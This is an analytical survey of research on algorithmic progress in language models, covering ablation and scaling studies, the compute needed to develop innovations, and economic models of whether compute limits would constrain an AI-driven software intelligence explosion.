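Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used published results instead of retraining old models. They collected the test losses of 231 language models on three standard collections of text and fitted a formula like this one:

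loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

Effective parameters and effective data are the actual quantities multiplied by factors that represent better methods and grow at a constant rate each year. In the version Ho and colleagues preferred, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Later papers often give the period as 2012 to 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it contributed 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

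Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. They saw no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and they warn that some methods may help only in large runs. They also couldn't separate the effects of better methods from those of better training text.

Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three with halving times of six to eight months, though one is the estimate from Ho and colleagues and another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A wider survey in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows that the rate is very uncertain, with the studies' error ranges running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

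### Why the estimate may be too high

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the formula assumes all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Some have better methods than others, and this affects how much data they use. A developer with an excellent method may need less data to beat its rivals. Extra data then seems to help less than it really does when researchers compare published models, so they attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

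The bias can also go the other way. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, statistical estimates overstate the contribution of data and understate progress in methods. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% with this bias and 93% with the opposite one.

Experiments that keep the method fixed suggest that Ho and colleagues' estimate of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress is too high. The experiments give an exponent β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues put it at about 0.04. The calculation of the yearly rate divides by β, so Whitfill's first guess is that the rate is nine times too high.

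Dividing the rate by nine would reduce the 22,000-fold gain over nine years to its ninth root, or about threefold. That seems too low, since Hernandez and Brown found that the Transformer could match a translation system from 2014 with 61 times less compute. Whitfill also says that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute their low value to the size of the models in their data. The bias is therefore a good reason to distrust the 22,000-fold figure, but it can't be used to correct the figure reliably.

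### Testing the inventions one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions the 22,000-fold gain consists of. They began with ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one component to see how much it contributes. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in older components and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

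| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer | Rescaling them after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a rule for a unit's output | GeLU | 1.17 times |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale values | Layer normalization | 1.09 times |
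| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Less than 1.05 times |

The gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer that combined an older output rule, rescaling, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold improvement in efficiency, but the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. They attribute this to parts of a design suiting each other. A Model T engine might work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates how much each part contributes.

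They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer reached the same loss with 7.9 times less compute. Adding other papers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts networks raised the total gain to about 76-fold, almost 300 times smaller than 22,000.

### Two changes that help more in large runs

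Gundlach and colleagues next trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, with up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from each loss and fitted a power law to the rest. For each tenfold increase in compute, the remaining loss fell by about 14% for the LSTM and 19% for the modern Transformer.

The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. Setting the two curves equal shows how fast:

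gain ∝ C^(1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Here C is the compute the LSTM uses, and 0.067 and 0.093 are the two exponents. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the gain by about 1.9. In the fitted curves, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

The retro Transformer improved almost as fast with added compute as the modern one, so the components invented after 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at any size. The choice of optimizer also made little difference to how fast the models improved with compute.

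The other change that helps more at scale is a new way to divide compute between parameters and data. Kaplan scaling, a rule OpenAI researchers published in 2020, put most of any increase in compute into parameters. Under this rule, ten times the compute meant 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind replaced it with Chinchilla scaling, which increases parameters and data by about the same factor.

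Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute this change saves. The saving is only about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, because the two rules recommend similar models at that scale, but it grows to about 18-fold at 10^24 FLOP. The calculation assumes that developers had been following the Kaplan rule, which isn't certain for many models.

The last step was to extend the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023:

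| Change | Gain | Share of total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

Two changes thus account for 88% of the gain. The total is still only 1/6.5 of 22,000, and better data or many small inventions might explain the difference. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law implies for hardware over ten years.

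### How growing compute can look like invention

Suppose researchers invent one new method in 2017 and nothing afterward. It makes a run of 10^19 FLOP 50 times as efficient, and this gain doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Training compute for notable models grows about 4.1-fold a year, so runs become ten times as large every 20 months. After five years, a typical run uses 10^22 FLOP and the gain is 400-fold. Someone who plots efficiency against time will see it double every 20 months and may wrongly conclude that researchers kept inventing better methods.

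The result also depends on the baseline. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the efficiency gain of a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays constant at twofold relative to an ordinary modern Transformer.

This may explain a large disagreement about how much compute the Transformer saves. Ho and colleagues estimated a 7.2-fold saving, with a range of 3.3 to 46, while Gundlach and colleagues estimated 352-fold for a 2023 training run. Ho and colleagues' formula includes steady yearly progress for all networks. If the Transformer's advantage grew each year because training runs were growing, the formula could have counted much of that advantage as general progress.

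*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme version of this idea:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling only A leaves capability at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better methods. Doubling both raises it to 400. The paper overstates Gundlach and colleagues' evidence that progress favors large runs by calling it conclusive.

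### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest LSTM in these experiments used about 10^17 FLOP by the usual rule, so the 2023 figure requires extending its curve by a factor of about 100,000. Over that range, small errors in the exponents have large effects. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in each direction. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold when they kept the measured results at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when they didn't. The two large changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so their share is more reliable than the total.

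The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs scale. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper.

No one has yet confirmed the result from published models. The data behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, include too few suitable models of different sizes to test whether gains depend on scale.

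### Better data as another explanation

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of the apparent progress in methods comes from better training text, though methods such as the Muon optimizer have recently begun to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training models with every combination of seven training methods and seven text collections, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025, and scoring them on ten fairly easy tests.

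At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text reduced the compute needed 12-fold compared with the text from 2019, and the newest method reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, well below the 44-fold that multiplying the two reductions would give. The gains overlapped, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations.

The modest gain from methods is expected, because the comparison starts after the switch to Transformers. The 12-fold gain from data matters more, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed at most a threefold gain from data in their small-scale total and left data out of the 3,360-fold figure. If Patel and Han are right, a researcher with little compute has gained more from recent progress than Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

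Patel and Han expect better data to help large models less than small ones, since large models have enough capacity to learn from both poor and good text. They also think recent work on methods was valuable mainly because it made large runs possible, by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Measurements at a fixed small scale don't capture that benefit.

Progress doesn't always seem to need larger training runs. Epoch AI points out that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data is a more plausible explanation for this than methods that help only at large scale.

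### How much compute it took to find 36 methods

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute was used to develop 36 innovations behind the pretraining of two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett, a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, read the original paper, added up the compute for all its experiments and noted the combined peak speed of the chips.

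The amount of compute varied widely. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Eight H100s at 40% utilization could do the same work in about three and a half hours. At the other extreme, a 2024 paper on training models to predict several tokens at once used 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, almost 10,000 times as much.

Nine of the 36 methods used negligible compute. Most of these were ways to split a training run across chips or to do the same calculation more efficiently. Researchers can test such methods with a few training steps, since the results should be mathematically the same as before, but the tests may need many chips. For ZeRO, which saves memory by dividing the data structures used in training among chips, the researchers used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

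Among the other 27, compute per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of 1.9 to 3.4. The speed of the hardware roughly doubled each year. Barnett cites Epoch AI's figure that the computing speed a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must also have spent more on experiments.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. They could have developed about half using no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half using hardware no faster than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that such limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

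### Testing the 50% figure

The hardware result is uncertain because Barnett's table gives a hardware speed for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Of those 23, 14 fall within the eight-chip cap. The share of all 36 within the cap could be anywhere from 39%, if all 13 missing innovations exceeded it, to 75%, if none did. The missing cases include eight of the ten innovations that used the most compute, so the lower part of this range seems more likely.

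A hardware cap also delays large experiments without ruling them out. Eight H100s at 40% utilization can do about 10^23 FLOP in a year. The experiments behind Chinchilla scaling used 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, so they would have taken about a year if the models fitted on the machine. Experiments on predicting several tokens at once would have taken almost four years.

Innovations have also used more compute over time, which the average doesn't show. In Barnett's table, 21 of the 28 innovations from before 2024 used less than 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s could do in about a week. All eight from 2024 used at least that much. The increase may partly reflect habit, because researchers with large clusters have little reason to use less compute. Still, if the trend continued until 2028, a typical innovation would take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and a cap that allowed half of the older methods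 would stop most new ones.

Failed trials could change the results more. Barnett counted only published experiments, leaving out abandoned ideas and early tests. If every published success required 35 attempts of the same size, as Karpathy's search on one small model might suggest, only 13 of the 36 innovations would fit within 2 × 10^21 FLOP, instead of 21. This is a pessimistic case because most failed tests are probably smaller than the final experiments. Barnett's figures also exclude later work to confirm that a method still helps in a large model, which often takes far more compute than the original experiments.

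However, researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for ideas that take little compute to test. Barnett therefore expects the simple count to exaggerate the harm from a cap. But those researchers might also have found different methods, better suited to small models than to large ones, and we can't tell from a list of past successes how useful those methods would have been.

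### Whether the two studies conflict

Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially, while Barnett expects caps alone to have a modest effect. The two conclusions are compatible because the compute needed to find a method can be very different from the compute at which it becomes valuable. Several innovations appear in both studies, including these four:

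| Innovation | Compute in the original experiments | Gain in a small run | Gain in a typical 2023 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP | About 6 times | 352 times |
| Rotary position encoding | 9.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 1.4 times | Probably similar |
| SwiGLU | 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.2 times | Probably similar |
| Chinchilla scaling | 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.2 times | 3.7 times |

The Transformer was one of the innovations that took the least compute to develop, and it was by far the most valuable. Its sixfold advantage over the LSTM was large enough to see in small experiments. A cap of eight H100s wouldn't have prevented its discovery, but a researcher who could train only small models would have missed most of the benefit.

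Both the discovery of Chinchilla scaling and its benefits depended on compute. The Chinchilla rule and OpenAI's earlier scaling rule hardly differ in small runs, so researchers had little chance of noticing OpenAI's mistake there, and correcting it saved little compute until runs became large. Part of the mistake came from how OpenAI's researchers counted parameters and set the learning rate, so a more careful analysis of small runs might have revealed it sooner.

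Barnett's count weights every innovation equally, so the share of innovations still possible under a cap is a poor guide to how much progress would remain. If a cap had blocked half the list but not the Transformer, most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured would still have been available to anyone with enough compute for large runs. If it had blocked only the Transformer, 35 of the 36 innovations would still have been possible, but much of the gain would have been lost unless someone found a substitute.

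Both studies cover pretraining, and Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023, before most of the recent progress in reinforcement learning. Researchers need a fairly capable model to test ideas for reinforcement learning, so finding these methods may take more compute than finding the Transformer did. However, the methods improved models without requiring larger pretraining runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models also use much more compute to answer each question.

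## What happens to the pace of AI when compute and research effort grow at different rates

Finding better methods takes both research work and compute, and the two have grown at different rates at AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, or roughly fivefold over two years.

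AI systems that do research could reverse this imbalance. A company might then produce far more research ideas than it has the compute to test.

### How compute and labor combine

Economists describe such situations with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. Here the inputs are research compute and labor. Labor means the work of choosing, coding and interpreting experiments, whether people or AI systems do it. A common form, with equal weight on both inputs, is

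research output = (½ × compute^p + ½ × labor^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose compute and labor both start at 1, so output is also 1, and then labor grows tenfold while compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, p is −1 and output rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even with unlimited labor, output can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. If σ is 1, output is the square root of compute times labor, or about 3.2.

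| σ | Output with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research effort is below 1, the two are complements, and the scarcer one holds back output. If it is above 1, they are substitutes. Either case seems plausible for AI research. Careful researchers can make do with less compute by learning more from old results and skipping experiments that are unlikely to help, but they still have to run some experiments.

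Higher research output doesn't speed up progress in proportion. Researchers working in parallel sometimes duplicate each other's work, and new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

### Two estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of compute and labor for the research it wants to do. The production function then implies

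ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. A company with a σ of 0.5 raises its compute per employee only 3.2-fold, so it spends less on compute than before. With a σ of 1 it raises compute per employee tenfold and spends the same.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased their compute per employee by an even larger factor. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which implies that compute and labor are strong substitutes.

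Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version of the model, in which research depends on the number of frontier-size experiments, those about as large as the company's training runs. Measured this way, the research input becomes more expensive over time instead of cheaper. If a dollar buys 49% more compute each year but the largest runs grow fivefold, an experiment of that size costs 3.4 times as much after a year. By their figures, the companies kept paying for these experiments as the price rose, which suggests that labor couldn't replace them. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

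Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The data for raw compute are better, but if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change σ, and it changes σ completely.

They also varied the data and the method:

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
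| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local pay levels used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is fair for the last column, but with different compute prices the raw-compute estimate falls below 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. Its margin of error includes 1, so the data are consistent with either.

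### The one-third assumption

None of the companies published its research compute for these years. Whitfill and Wu estimated each company's training compute from the models it released and assumed that research compute was always a third of that. The ratio comes from a report that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research and $3 billion on training in 2024.

Assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute fixes the number of frontier-size experiments at the same level for every company and every year. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Under this assumption, research compute adds no information beyond training compute, so once the equation includes training compute, relative prices can explain only differences in headcount. The estimate near zero therefore means that headcount hardly moved with relative prices, and it is weak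 evidence of how the companies used their experiments.

Later spending estimates don't support the ratio either. Epoch AI points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates "training" from "research", and much of the $3 billion probably paid for experiments. The shares that Denain and Wu estimated for final training runs imply much more research per dollar of final training:

| Company | Share for final training runs | Other research and development compute per dollar of final training |
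|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu's assumption | 75% | $0.33 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | $9.40 |

The ratios are 10 to 28 times the assumed value. The gap would be smaller in FLOP, but OpenAI's ratio would still be 14 times the assumed value even if experiments had half the utilization of final runs.

A wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimate of σ as long as it stays the same over time, because the constant in the equation absorbs it. The calculation also allows for lasting differences between companies. Changes in the ratio over time do distort the estimate of σ, and the figures for MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI each cover only about one year.

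OpenAI's spending in 2025 suggests that the ratio of research and development compute to the largest training run can change quickly. The company's spending on research and development compute nearly doubled that year, while GPT-5 took only about a sixth of the training compute of GPT-4.5, so the ratio rose more than tenfold. This happened just after Whitfill and Wu's data end, but it makes it hard to believe that the ratio was constant over the previous eleven years.

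If companies ran fewer frontier-size experiments as the price rose, they were replacing some of them with labor or smaller experiments, and the true σ is higher than the second estimate. If they ran more, σ may well be close to zero.

### How the number of large experiments can fall while compute grows

A company can have more compute every year and still be able to afford fewer frontier-size experiments. Suppose it starts with enough research compute for ten experiments as large as the largest run. If its compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI gives for quarterly chip sales, while the largest runs grow fivefold, the number of such experiments halves every year:

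| Year | Research compute | Largest run | Frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 156 | 125 | 1.25 |

After three years, the company has almost 16 times as much research compute, but not enough for even two experiments of that size. To keep running ten experiments a year, its researchers have to halve the size of their runs relative to the largest run each year. These runs still grow 2.5-fold a year in FLOP, but predicting the largest run from them gets harder because the gap in size keeps widening.

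The leading companies have been buying compute faster than chip sales grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. How much compute that buys depends on prices:

| Change in what a dollar buys | Growth in compute | Frontier-size experiments, starting from ten |
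|---|---|---|
| Rental prices rise 30%, as they did in early 2026 | 2.3 times | 4.6 |
| No change | 3 times | 6 |
| 49% more, the trend since 2023 | 4.5 times | 8.9 |

Epoch AI expected growth of about fourfold, which would leave eight of the ten. Even on the most favorable line, spending would have to grow about 3.4-fold to keep up with a fivefold increase in the compute used by the largest runs, so tripling the budget falls slightly short.

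The table assumes that research gets a constant share of OpenAI's compute and that the company's largest runs follow the general trend. GPT-5 didn't follow that trend, so a company can also increase the number of its large experiments by limiting the size of its final run.

### Would automated researchers run short of compute?

Some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without any new hardware. The main objection is that the systems would have to wait for experiments to run. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the outcome depends on σ, which measures how easily research effort can substitute for compute. If σ is below 1, an explosion is impossible unless human researchers could have produced one on their own, and Whitfill and Wu find it implausible that they could have. If σ is above 1, the outcome depends on how quickly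 new ideas get harder to find.

Tom Davidson examines the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed to US manufacturing, where one study put σ between labor and capital (mainly machines and buildings) at 0.7. With equal weights, the production function implies a maximum speedup from unlimited labor of

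maximum speedup = 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| σ | Maximum speedup on fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 | No limit |

If σ is 0.7, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could speed up progress at most fivefold, and progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find. Davidson thinks any limit below tenfold is implausible and that σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1.

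Several of Davidson's reasons concern evidence from other industries. Studies of those industries usually cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, while automated research could multiply labor by thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganize around a plentiful input, and fast AI systems might do this in days or weeks.

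Other reasons are specific to AI. Abundant researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and remove waste from every part of the software. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same chips.

Davidson doubts that algorithmic progress depends on frontier-size experiments, though a skeptic could argue that only these count and that better algorithms don't make more of them possible. According to Davidson, the number of frontier-size experiments the world could run has fallen a great deal over the past ten years, because training runs grew much faster than the total supply of compute. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

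This is a good argument against a σ near zero. With that σ, halving the number of experiments every year would halve research output every year, whatever happened to labor. The argument is weaker evidence about what would happen with fixed compute, because companies' total compute and the size of their final runs both grew enormously over those ten years. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from using a few methods in ever larger runs, and that source of progress would end if training compute stopped growing. Epoch AI considers these scale-dependent methods a compute bottleneck for automated research. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, likewise thinks the main question is whether key improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

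Davidson also says that the exact value of σ between 0.83 and 1 makes little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. Under the formula, however, the difference seems to appear sooner, since 1,000 times the labor raises output about 10-fold when σ is 0.83 and 32-fold when σ is 1.

Progress may not sustain itself even if σ is 1. Economists measure the returns to research by how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, and self-sustaining acceleration needs a value above 1. Ho and Whitfill point out that automation multiplies only the labor. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, doubling labor alone raises effort by 26%, so the effective returns are a third as large. That puts their estimate for AI companies below 1. Most published central estimates of the full returns are between 0.8 and 2, and a third of that is 0.3 to 0.7.

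Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance of an explosion despite compute limits. He defined an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year, without more hardware.

### What the 2026 models include

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats compute for experiments as a separate input that could hold back progress. In its calculation, progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that using Claude made them four times as productive, after Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points. That is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the 15% threshold.

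The economists think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising. The 9% is an average over a period when companies' compute for experiments was growing, so it can't show how much smaller the gain would be if compute stopped growing while AI labor multiplied. The paper has no reliable value of σ for estimating that difference, and it calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive.

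*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models only the compute used to run AI researchers, leaving out compute for experiments and training. In this model, progress sustains itself if AI takes over additional research tasks quickly enough and the compute needed to run it also falls quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations.

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability and says the model can't show whether a shortage of experiments would prevent an explosion. Adding a fixed supply of experiments that labor can't fully replace would make self-sustaining progress harder to reach. The model is more useful for showing that AI labor may itself be a limit. In 80% of simulations, the efficiency of running AI researchers was the tighter constraint.

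### How efficiently AI chooses experiments

A researcher who picks better experiments needs less compute to reach the same result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight unpublished AI research problems, such as choosing training text or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results but can't write the code. A separate coding agent, the same one in every test, carries out the experiments. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100.

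Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. They used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. If a model needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours, its compute multiplier is 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

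Final scores improved more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' scores about every 15 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. Recent models therefore reach a good result much faster than earlier ones did, but the quality of the result after 40 hours has risen at the same pace as before.

Some of the data bear directly on whether labor can replace compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, it used experimental compute about 1.4 times as efficiently, but the total cost rose 53%. The uncertainty range for the efficiency gain includes no improvement, though efficiency also rose with more thinking across the model's lower settings. At least on small problems, extra thinking seems to save some experiments.

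The problems are easier than much of the research at leading companies, because each has a clear score and needs only one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few problems that drop could be due to chance. Unlike the best human experts, the models rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was luck.

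None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. None of the human submissions did either, so this may be due more to the problems than to AI.

Faster progress in choosing experiments would make a shortage of compute less serious. Jaffe and Sherburn added their trend to the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and found that progress would sustain itself for most of the plausible values if AI ran the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would not sustain itself when experiments took more than about 30% of spending. This extrapolation, which they call naive, assumes that a skill measured on one H100 improves just as fast in research that uses thousands of chips.

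### Three cases

The table applies the production function to one year of growth, with compute and labor both starting at 1. The growth rates are illustrative:

| Case | Compute | Labor | Output at σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing | 3 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Compute growth slows | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Labor surges, compute is fixed | 1 | 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |

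OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in 2025. Research and training received about half of it, down from around three-quarters in 2024, so their compute grew about threefold. When compute and labor grow at similar rates, the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) hardly matters.

It matters much more whether compute is measured as a total or by the number of frontier-size experiments it can support. If compute triples while the largest runs grow fivefold, the number of frontier-size experiments falls to 0.6 of its earlier level. With an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor (σ) of 0.5, research output then falls to 0.95 of its earlier level, even though labor has more than doubled.

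Leading companies can keep up this growth for a while by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five best-equipped developers at the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents, out of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. In an Epoch AI example, two companies together start with 20% of the total and grow their compute a third faster than the world as a whole. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% after five.

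**Compute growth slows.** Once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, their compute can't grow much faster than total chip production. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, but investment in AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. If a dollar buys 49% more compute each year, quadrupling compute annually requires spending to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $7 trillion in 2029.

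If spending stayed level, the stock of compute would still grow, because companies would keep adding better chips to the ones they have. After a year in which the stock tripled, it would grow by a factor of about 2.0 in the first year of level spending, 1.7 in the second and 1.6 in the third, if no chips wore out. Research output would rise more slowly at every value of σ. But the largest runs would probably grow more slowly too, so the number of frontier-size experiments might stop falling.

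**Labor surges while compute is fixed.** This is the only case in which σ dominates the result. Depending on σ, the same hundredfold rise in labor gives an output anywhere from 2 to 30. This case also has the least evidence, because no company has yet had a hundred times as much research labor with the same compute.

The table leaves out the chips needed to run AI systems as researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose a company with fixed compute moved half its experimental chips to running AI researchers, and its research labor rose a hundredfold as a result. Output would still be 29 times its original level at a σ of 2, but only about 1.0 times that level at a σ of 0.5.
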